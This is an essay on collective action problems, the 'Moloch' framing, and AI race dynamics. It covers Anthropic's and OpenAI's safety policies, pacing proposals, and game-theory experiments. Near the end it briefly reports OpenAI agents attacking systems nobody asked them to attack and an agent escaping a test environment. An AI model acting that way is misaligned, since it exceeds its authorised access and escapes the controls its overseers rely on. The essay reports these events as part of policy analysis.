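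In 2024, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, started the thread *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent* to match the community's terms with academic ones. One person matched "Moloch" with the tragedy of the commons, another preferred "coordination failure due to positional arms race", and others thought it simply meant that players can get stuck at the worse of several equilibria. These are three different problems, so "Moloch" isn't a synonym for any one of them. The only older term broad enough to replace it is "collective action problem", which is just as vague about causes.

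One contributor to the thread distinguished reinventing the wheel from rebranding it. Alexander was plainly rebranding, since his list opens with the prisoner's dilemma. Rebranding can still put up barriers between groups who study the same thing, but it can also attract people who would never have opened a textbook. Second Renaissance, which found the term redundant, suspects that Alexander's essay introduced many people to collective action problems. The essay also interested some researchers, including Stuart Armstrong, whose model of racing AI teams predates it. He considered a project on the idea at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under a more respectable name such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". This is some evidence, though anecdotal, that the name helps people learn and remember the idea.

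Another defence came from one of Ritchie's readers, who thought the term refers to an especially harmful kind of collective action problem. That would be a good reason to keep it if people used it only for, say, cases where competition eliminates anyone who holds back. But Ritchie used it for climate change, and no country has been eliminated because it cut its emissions.

### Is a lack of coordination a cause?

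The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that the situations Alexander describes exist, but denies that Moloch explains them. In a dialogue Ngo wrote between two friends, Carl blames almost all human suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, and not on Moloch, as Allen first assumes. Mot stands for the lack of technology, such as a cure for a disease that nobody can treat yet. Allen objects that no force is holding technology back, because being without it is the default and people have to work hard to change that. Carl agrees, and asks why the same isn't true of coordination.

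It is true to say that an open fishery collapsed because the fleets didn't coordinate, but fleets without an agreement are not unusual. The villagers of Törbel are a more surprising case. They limited their cows because they had a rule about winter feed and were willing to enforce it.

An absence can still be a cause in the ordinary sense. If your plants die because a neighbour forgot to water them, you blame the neighbour and not the millions of other people who didn't water them either, because only the neighbour had promised to. Similarly, "they failed to coordinate" explains much more if there was a treaty or a regulator that should have worked than if nobody had ever set one up.

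Carl thinks Moloch seems a better explanation than Mot because people imagine they could "just agree" to coordinate. Alexander contrasts traps with a garden under a single gardener, which makes coordination sound like putting one person in charge. Carl thinks coordination is more like technology. People had to invent the limited liability company, which he considers as important for prosperity as the steam engine. Even when the idea for a better arrangement is simple, someone has to win over the people involved, balance their interests and fix whatever goes wrong. The arrangement must also be hard to hijack, since fascist and communist dictators rose to power by praising cooperation.

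Ngo would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but remove it from explanations. He is wary of "coordination failure" too, because it suggests a threshold between enough coordination and too little. He compares this to calling every car that can't exceed 80 miles an hour a technology failure. His criticism is fair for the broad sense of the phrase, but in the strict sense, whether another equilibrium would be better for everyone is a yes-or-no question.

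A commenter replied that coordination failures deserve special attention because they come before technological ones. How people coordinate affects what they build, and can lead them to make social media that maximises the time users spend on it instead of something they would value more. But coordination can also depend on technology, since the monitoring that helps sustain cooperation in the repeated arms game often relies on satellites and sensors. Even if coordination does come first, its importance doesn't make its absence a force.

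A better reply is that Ngo's comparison fits strict coordination failures, in which the better arrangement holds once people reach it, more closely than it fits social dilemmas. A village that has learned to make wheels is unlikely to give them up, because each cart owner is better off with wheels whatever the neighbours do. On Alexander's lake, by contrast, every farmer who runs a filter could gain $299 a month by disconnecting it. The cost of the filter pulls the group back, as selection does in Wilberg's evolutionary model, and calling that cost Moloch doesn't identify a further cause.

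### Countries or coal companies?

One of Ritchie's readers thought she had blamed the wrong culprit. Burning coal pollutes the air at home as well as warming the planet, and the reader argued that wind and solar power are now cheaper, so a country would gain by switching whatever other countries did. On this view, the transition is slow because badly designed markets and captured regulators protect the fossil fuel industry, and talk of a trap between countries distracts from confronting the industry.

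Suppose that closing a country's coal plants would cost their owners $3 billion and give 50 million other residents cleaner air worth $100 each, or $5 billion in total. The country would then gain $2 billion whatever other countries do, even without counting the benefit to the climate. If the plants stay open, other countries' emissions can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that the owners would spend up to $3 billion on lobbying to keep the plants open, while no other resident would gain more than $100 from closing them.

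This is still a collective action problem in Olson's sense, but among the residents of one country. The owners are getting what they want, and calling the situation a trap that everyone hates would help them by hiding that.

Whether real countries are in this position depends on the costs. Another reader objected that natural gas burns fairly cleanly, that smoke from Chinese coal drifts to Korea and Japan, and that solar power needs expensive backup. If switching still costs a country more than it gains at home, the trap between countries is real. Both diagnoses can also be true, since an industry that opposes a climate treaty can cite the lack of one as a reason for its own country not to act.

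### The race as an alibi

The people who talk most about the AI race often have a stake in what others conclude about it. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and lobbyists cited China when they asked Congress to block state AI regulation for ten years. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than AI whose goals don't quite match ours.

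The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that a race needs a finish line. The space race had the Moon landing, but a country that gets ahead in AI will still have rivals. To win for good, it would have to conquer them or destroy their ability to do research. Leads also tend to be short because knowledge spreads, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. OpenAI revealed little about how it made its first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its own reasoning model four months later.

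A race without a finish line can still be a trap. Neither the two countries in the arms game nor the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a finish line. The argument about leaks is stronger because leaks change the payoffs. If being ahead is worth $1 billion a month, a four-month lead is worth $4 billion and a two-year lead $24 billion, so the faster knowledge spreads, the less a company gains by cutting corners to get ahead. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. They also consider whether self-improving AI could give the leader a lasting advantage, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let others catch up.

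They also argue that talk of a race gives AI companies a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety, and that it is self-fulfilling. When one country invests heavily because it believes it is in a race, its rival sees a threat and does the same, which seems to confirm the belief.

The second charge holds only in some games. In the example from the previous section with a 20% risk of disaster, a company should pause if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts out 60% sure. Pausing is then worth −10.4 on average and building −13.2, so it pauses. If speeches about the race lower its confidence to 30%, pausing is worth −18.2 and building −15.6, so it builds. The speeches have started a race without changing the danger or the prizes. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company would have built anyway. Race talk can therefore create a race by changing expectations only if the situation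 is something like a stag hunt. It could also create one by changing the payoffs, for instance by persuading a government to subsidise speed.

The two charges also have different implications for blame. A company using the race as an alibi would have cut corners even without rivals, whereas one caught in a self-fulfilling race is under real pressure, even if that pressure began as a mistake. Grace's warning against inferring incentives from behaviour applies here, because both companies would act the same way.

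The phrase "the race" can also obscure who is competing. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, points out that in the usual American story the competitors are countries, not firms seeking customers. It prefers to describe AI as an ordinary global market in which American and Chinese companies depend on each other and users choose from both. This may underrate the military side, but the distinction between countries and firms is useful because an American company's closest competitor may well be another American company. A law that slowed both equally would not change their positions relative to each other. A company that invokes China to oppose such a law needs to show that Chinese developers are close enough behind for the delay to matter.

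### Did rivalry loosen safety commitments?

The best-documented case is Anthropic's. In September 2023 the company published a policy that committed it to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

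Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes its loosened commitment to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It loosened the commitment because it expected rivals to force the choice later.

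Anthropic (2026) gave a more mixed explanation when it announced the change. Tests could no longer show that its models were safe from misuse in making biological weapons, but they didn't show that the danger was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the highest level of security against theft by foreign governments would probably require help from national security agencies.

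Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, puts even less weight on rivals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes the revision as mainly a correction of design flaws. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed the next threshold could have meant halting development for years, so the company had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. He thought people would assess risks more honestly if the consequences were less drastic.

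Rivalry still matters in this account because it helps make a long halt so unattractive. Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic stopped alone, other developers would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He also denied that today's situation is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also profit from each other's restraint, so this doesn't rule one out. The answer depends on whether those companies would prefer a pause by everyone to a race. If they wouldn't, no alternative is better for all the companies, and "collective action problem" is the wrong name for a conflict between companies that want to slow down and companies that don't.

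The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that from its second version the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The policy now starts from looser requirements that Anthropic may tighten, instead of strict ones that it could relax. Anthropic kept all the safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

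OpenAI had already left itself a similar option. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall danger.

There is good evidence that at least one leading company weakened a commitment partly because it expected competition, and that another had planned for the possibility. This counts against treating the race as pure rhetoric. But most of the evidence is companies' explanations of their own decisions, and a company that wanted an excuse would give the same explanation.

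Some critics accept that the pressure is real but hold the companies responsible for it. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, from March 2026, quotes Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. He argued that the companies had spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law. Commenters on Karnofsky's post similarly thought that company leaders could help create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Game theory tables hide this responsibility because they treat the payoffs as given, even though a company that lobbies against a law and then says it can't be careful without one has helped to set those payoffs.

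Axios also describes a case in which one customer applied the pressure. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of them and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI's willingness to step in made Anthropic's refusal less effective, as theories of races would predict. But a government department chose to impose the penalty, and calling it "race dynamics" would leave that out. Refusing also had a benefit for Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

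### One decision under three headings

Writers on AI risk don't agree on how to distinguish race dynamics from other problems. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey written as a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) list race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability as five things that make every AI risk worse. They distinguish races, in which competition directly undermines safety, from collective action problems, which are failures to cooperate that often follow from competition. But in the section on races, they call the result a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like.

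Their separate heading for indifference, which covers companies that knowingly sell harmful products, is more useful. Ford, for example, calculated that paying for lawsuits would cost less than recalling a car whose fuel tank could explode in a collision. It chose to put its customers and other people on the road at risk to save money, and wasn't trapped into doing so. The headings still overlap, since Grey and Segerie add that competition might lead AI developers to release systems they know to be unsafe.

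A company's decision to release a model before it has finished testing could therefore go under any of three headings. The table sorts the possible explanations by what the company would have preferred.

| Why the company didn't wait | Would it have waited if it knew its rivals would? | Would it prefer that everyone waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Social dilemma | no | yes |
| Strict coordination failure | yes | yes |
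| Indifference | no | no |

An outsider sees only the early release, and an indifferent company has every reason to claim it belongs in one of the first two rows. Anthropic's new policy provides one possible check. The company promises to delay if it develops a model that can dramatically speed up research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. A company in that position that didn't delay could no longer blame its rivals. The check is imperfect because the company itself judges how far ahead it is, and Karnofsky admits that competitors' capabilities are very hard to know.

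Grey and Segerie also note that drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators must approve each drug and injured patients can sue. This supports Ngo's point about explanation, because both industries are competitive, so competition alone can't explain why one is more careful. But their example of OxyContin, a painkiller its maker kept promoting aggressively after learning it was addictive, shows that such rules don't stop every indifferent company.

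### Does "externality" do any better?

In Pigou's version, "externality" is clearer than "Moloch" about who harms whom. For example, a landowner's rabbits eat a farmer's crops. But critics on the left argue that "externality" also hides power and responsibility, and they trace part of the problem to Coase.

*Is Climate Change an Externality?*, by the legal scholar Madison Condon, discusses the version of this argument that the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni makes in *Free Gifts*. Battistoni agrees with Coase that pollution isn't fundamentally different from other things that markets allocate, but draws the opposite lesson. She suggests that if the people who suffer from pollution can't bargain as equals with those who profit from it, the results of other markets may also reflect unequal power.

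When the victims of pollution are poor, ownership can determine whether the pollution happens, even if bargaining costs nothing, whereas with the mill and the hotel it affected only who got the money. Suppose a factory saves $1 million by dumping waste in a river used by a thousand poor villagers. Each would want at least $2,000 to accept the pollution but can afford only $500 to prevent it. If the villagers own the rights to the river, the factory would have to pay them at least $2 million, more than it would save, so the river stays clean. If the factory owns the rights, the villagers can raise only $500,000, so the river is polluted. Economists know about this effect and can describe it without new concepts, but someone who hears only that the pollution is an externality may not think to ask who owns the river or how they came to own it.

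Condon would prefer to treat climate change as a moral harm, and she mentions prosecuting fossil fuel companies for homicide as one possibility. Courts punished polluters for nuisance long before Pigou, basing their judgments on what neighbours owe each other rather than on efficiency. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 also requires limits that protect public health, regardless of what level of pollution might be "optimal".

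Her best example is the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. Before it existed, cutting pollution seemed so expensive that it might bankrupt the car industry. Manufacturers invented it only because the law threatened to shut them down, and the costs then became manageable. On Alexander's lake, the farms would be right to pollute if a filter cost $1,200 a month. But if the threat of closure led someone to invent a $300 filter, each farm would earn $700 a month with clean water instead of nothing. An economist who took the original cost as fixed would have recommended leaving the lake dirty. The risk is that no one invents the cheaper filter and farms close for no economic gain.

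Describing harm in terms of blame also has limits. In the lake example, the farmers all harm one another, so all of them would be to blame. Battistoni blames capitalism more than individual wrongdoers, so her view is closer to Alexander's than one might expect, since he also blames the system. Condon is more willing to blame particular companies. But she thinks she and Battistoni would agree on democratic control over what corporations invest in as the remedy, whether or not they call climate change an externality.

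## Does the diagnosis change which remedy works?

The diagnosis changes which remedy works, and especially how long it has to last. A group stuck at the worse of two equilibria may need only one push to reach the better one, whereas a group in a social dilemma returns to its old behavior once the pressure stops. Laboratory experiments support the claim about social dilemmas well, but they support the claim about single pushes only under some conditions.

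Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote the model of the AGI race, summarised the usual advice in a textbook table. The table also appears in *Summing Up Social Dilemmas*, a set of University of Chicago lecture slides.

| Problem | Remedies | How long they must last |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Pigouvian tax or subsidy, regulation | Long run |
| Coordination problem | Leadership and communication | Short run |
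| Coordination problem | Insurance | Long run |
| Commitment problem | Enforceable contracts, limits on discretion, vertical integration | Long run |

Bueno de Mesquita calls all of these "social dilemmas", using the term more loosely than Dawes, whose social dilemmas belong in the externality row. A *commitment problem* arises when someone would gain by making a promise now but will have a reason to break it later. An AI company that promises to stop if its models become dangerous has this problem if continuing will be more profitable at that point. Vertical integration means merging with the other party, such as a supplier, so that there is no separate party who could cheat.

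Unlike the other remedies for coordination problems, deposit insurance has to stay in place, even if the government never pays out, because depositors could lose confidence and start a bank run on any day.

### One push or permanent pressure

The two versions of Alexander's lake show why the remedies differ. Suppose the government pays $300 a month to every farm that runs a filter. On the original lake, each farm then gains $1 a month by filtering, and the water clears. But once the payments stop, each farm can again gain $299 a month by disconnecting its filter, so the lake soon fills with waste.

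On the lake where restaurants pay a bonus if all thousand farms filter, one month of payments could be enough, at a cost to the government of $300,000. After that, no farm would want to disconnect its filter. The government could spend even less by guaranteeing $300 to any farm that filtered while others didn't. If every farm believed the guarantee, they would all filter and the government would pay nothing. The same guarantee would fail on the original lake, because a farm there gains by disconnecting even when it is certain that all the others will filter.

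The better equilibrium can be fragile, though, because a single broken filter could undo it. Without a guarantee, a farm on the restaurants' lake should filter only if it is about 75% sure that all 999 others will, which means being about 99.97% sure of each one.

### Can people climb out of a bad equilibrium?

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a game much like Bryant's on groups of 14 to 16 students. Each student picked a number from 1 to 7, representing effort, and earned

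$0.60 + $0.20 × (the lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (the student's own number).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1, but a student who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 got only $0.10. If each of the others will pick either 7 or 1, then 7 is the better choice only for someone who is more than 50% sure that nobody will pick 1. With 14 other players, that means being about 95% sure that each will pick 7.

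About a third of the students began with 7. But every group contained someone who chose 4 or less, and the rest soon lowered their choices to match. By the tenth round, 72% were choosing 1.

The experimenters then made high numbers free for five rounds, and nearly all the students moved up to 7. When the experimenters brought the cost back, most students returned to 1 within another five rounds. This is hard to explain with the theory, because choosing 7 together was still an equilibrium and everyone had just seen the group do it.

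Group size seems to be a large part of the explanation. When the experimenters had fixed pairs play the same game, 12 of 14 pairs ended up choosing 7. In a pair, a player needs to be only 50% sure that the other will choose 7.

In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper had more success with a temporary bonus. Their "firms" had four employees, who each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each employee earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they worked, plus a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least. The bonus was 6 points for the first ten rounds, and in most firms employees ended up working little or not at all. Brandts and Cooper then raised it to 8, 10 or 14 points.

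| Bonus per hour | Points each if all work 40 hours | How sure an employee must be of each colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 94% |
| 8 | 320 | 85% |
| 10 | 400 | 79% |
| 14 | 560 | 71% |

The last column assumes that each colleague works either 40 hours or not at all. Effort rose after Brandts and Cooper increased the bonus, and a large increase worked no better than a small one. When they later cut the bonus, effort mostly stayed high.

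Size may not fully explain the contrast with the larger groups. In the earlier experiment, high numbers were temporarily free to choose, so choosing 7 revealed little about what a student would do once effort cost money again. By contrast, an employee who works 40 hours for a higher bonus still takes a risk, and colleagues can see that.

Other experiments have given this conclusion mixed support. Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving Coordination Failure with "All-or-None" Group-Level Incentives*, used flat rewards and penalties that depended on the whole group reaching a target, and the gains tended to vanish once the incentives ended. Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum Effort in the Minimum-Effort Game*, found that groups in Denmark often reached high effort without any intervention, so groups don't always collapse to low effort. In a 2007 follow-up, *It's What You Say, Not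 What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper let managers send messages to employees. Messages worked better than higher bonuses, especially when managers asked for a specific high effort and explained how everybody would benefit. This fits the entry for leadership and communication in Bueno de Mesquita's table.

Growing a group slowly can help too. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber started with pairs and added members one or a few at a time until there were twelve. Some of these groups kept their effort high when newcomers could see how the group had behaved before, while groups that began with twelve members did not. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement among a few AI companies that others could join later.

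### What happens when punishment stops?

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) studied a social dilemma. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2. If everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

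In the rounds with punishment, members saw each other's contributions and could pay to reduce each other's earnings. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were about 38% of the tokens without punishment and 85% with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, the averages were 19% and 58%. Contributions dropped quickly when punishment ended, as the theory predicts.

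But the theory doesn't explain why anyone punished free riders. Purely selfish players would have left the punishing to others, particularly in groups they would never meet again. People punished because they were angry at free riders, and this provided much of the enforcement that would otherwise require a tax collector.

This kind of enforcement can also fail. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, repeated the experiment in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, people who had contributed little often punished those who had contributed a lot, and the option to punish did little to increase cooperation. Punishment is also expensive. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, found that it didn't make groups richer over ten rounds but did over fifty, because members eventually cooperated enough that they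 seldom needed punishing. Enforcement in a social dilemma therefore has to last, although less punishment may be needed over time.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The same danger can produce either kind of problem, depending on what people know about it. In an experiment reported in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten players try to avoid a catastrophe. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, the first ten costing €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players could announce nonbinding targets and pledges.

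If the other nine players have contributed 135 chips, the last player can supply the missing 15 for €6, get €0.75 back and avoid losing €15. That is worthwhile, so everyone contributing 15 is an equilibrium. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach 150 alone. This is a coordination problem, and eight of ten groups solved it.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each chip after the first 100 lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the player who contributed the chip, who also received the usual 5 cents, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten players together. The group would therefore have done best by contributing all 200 chips, but a player acting alone had no financial reason to contribute the expensive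 ones. The uncertainty turned the coordination problem into a social dilemma, and groups contributed so little that catastrophe was almost certain.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect. Groups did about as well when the loss was somewhere between €10 and €20 as when they knew it was €15. In a 2014 follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of possible thresholds. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and nearly always failed when it was wide.

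Groups that know the threshold can still fail to reach it. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each of six students €40 and asked the group to contribute €120 in total over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing the money they had left. Half of the groups succeeded when the chance was 90%, one in ten when it was 50% and none when it was 10%. The failures at 10% aren't really failures of coordination, because paying a fair share leaves a student with €20, while keeping everything is worth €36 on average.

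AI developers face something close to the uncertain version. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know where the safety threshold is, but nobody knows how capable a real AI system can become before people lose control of it. If the danger could start at almost any level of capability, one company's restraint lowers the risk only slightly, and mutual fear of disaster may not be enough to sustain an agreement.

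### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the prospect of AI automating AI research. More than 1,300 people had signed by September. They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier development, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

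AI labs' reluctance to slow down unless others do is as typical of a stag hunt as of the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the statement because it helped to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. As in the country of electric shocks, common knowledge could be enough to change what people do if the race is a stag hunt, but not if it is a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

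The request for tools makes sense under either diagnosis. If the companies need assurance, verification lets each see that the others have slowed down. If they would be tempted to cheat, verification exposes cheating early enough for rivals or a government to respond. Fortune (2026) also emphasised verifying a slowdown and applying the same rules to every company at the same time, and reported that some experts favour a deal like the nuclear arms agreements. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, without waiting for governments.

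In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its training methods and whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with evaluators.

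The evaluators address assurance, but the agreement between companies requires enforcement. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Amodei also had outsiders in mind, and wrote the essay partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that loss would fall on people who own no part of an AI company.

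In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved further towards enforcement by outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. That makes the problem harder to classify, because a company may prefer a slower race to the present one without preferring a pause to either.

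In the same essay, Amodei also argues that companies can compete to be safer. When job applicants choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If the rewards are large enough, being careful is in a company's own interest and there is no dilemma. But this can work only for practices that applicants and customers can see. Amodei adds that it works best for the leading company, which gives a careful company a reason to race for the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

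OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI wanted the first limit to depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. It didn't say where that limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

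OpenAI's proposal includes no penalties, so it treats the problem mainly as one of assurance, although Altman and Brockman also say society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would give people outside the companies a say. The proposal also sets no numerical limit, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests that this omission matters. A definite limit gives companies something to coordinate on even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. But a company that thinks the true danger lies far beyond the limit may still be tempted to cross it in secret.

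OpenAI has done some things that could make such assurance more believable. It said publicly that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well its models predict text, although this gave rivals a better idea of the company's position. Others learn more from a step that sets the actor back than from one that doesn't, as with working 40 hours in Brandts and Cooper's game.

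Pachocki proposed *perplexity* as the measure. A perplexity of 8 means that a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But perplexity describes a model only after the first stage of training, so it doesn't count reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan warned that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

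This makes enforcement more important than OpenAI's proposal suggests. If every company respects the limit but still gains by doing more reinforcement learning whatever the others do, the companies remain in a social dilemma, now over reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capabilities at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, two years under a perfectly enforced limit would still bring about a year's worth of progress. Ivanov cautions that the leading companies' models may behave differently, particularly if a limit made reinforcement learning their main way to advance.

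### Making secret progress visible

The best theoretical argument for the embedded evaluators is Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress can turn pacing into a social dilemma. In their example, the disaster hazard is 6% a year. If companies see each other's progress a year late, each can gain by secretly breaking away, and a tax or penalty would be needed to stop them. If evaluators cut the lag to six months, pacing becomes an equilibrium, and the fear of setting off a race is enough to sustain it.

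The companies themselves enforce pacing in this equilibrium. Each paces as long as everything it sees suggests that its rival is pacing too, and switches permanently to racing if it sees anything else. Fudenberg and Koh show that when racing is a credible threat, this strategy can support pacing whenever both companies always expect pacing to be worth at least as much as racing. But a false alarm could start the race everybody was trying to avoid, so evaluators would need to be accurate as well as quick.

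Evaluators can make companies' progress more visible, but that alone doesn't get companies that are already racing to start pacing themselves. For that, they would still need something like a jointly announced pledge. The pledge also needs evaluators, because without them companies would be tempted to cheat in secret if their progress could stay hidden for long enough.

Safety research is similarly limited. It makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, but Fudenberg and Koh found that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can. This happens when the hazard grows in proportion to AI's lead over safety, but not too steeply.

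Monitoring and reassurance don't help if the companies would rather race than pace, as they would at a hazard of 3% a year. The students in Milinski's experiment who faced a 10% risk were in much the same position, except that they endangered only their own money. If the companies also endanger other people, the remedy has to make them take that harm into account, through taxes, liability or binding limits. Only Amodei's November outline for legislation clearly includes such a remedy.

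### Computing power, mergers and public projects

Governments could also change the conditions of the race instead of regulating its speed directly, and many proposals would do this by restricting the computing power that companies can use. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on the number of firms. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous in a crowded market, so a restriction helps there. When there are few firms, extra resources make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety, so a restriction would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived.

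The effect reverses at the market size where AGI stops being worth having for the firm that achieves it. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the market is above or below that size, and the companies may disagree about this.

Since more firms make the race riskier in this model, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that the answer might be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. Because incentives keep pushing firms towards speed, such policies would have to last as long as the race did. They might also raise prices and concentrate power, which are harms that a count of catastrophes would miss.

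A public project could also help if it put safety before speed. It would add another competitor but offer a safer route to AGI, and the private firms would become more cautious in response. The Harris School of Public Policy mentions that Switzerland is developing something similar. Public ownership alone wouldn't bring this benefit, because a government that thinks moving too slowly is the greater risk, as Hegseth does, might run a project that made the race worse.

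### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics object that coordinated slowing would protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. The company was preparing to go public and had been profitable for two straight quarters when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

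The objection has a sound economic basis. Companies in a price war are also in a social dilemma, and a cartel gets them out of it by monitoring its members and punishing those that cheat. A pacing agreement would use the same methods, and both would restrict competition. But a cartel harms customers, whereas a pacing agreement protects outsiders from a disaster, though it also delays products they may want. Whether a pacing agreement is justified depends on how likely and how severe the disaster is, and the companies' wish for an agreement is not evidence of either.

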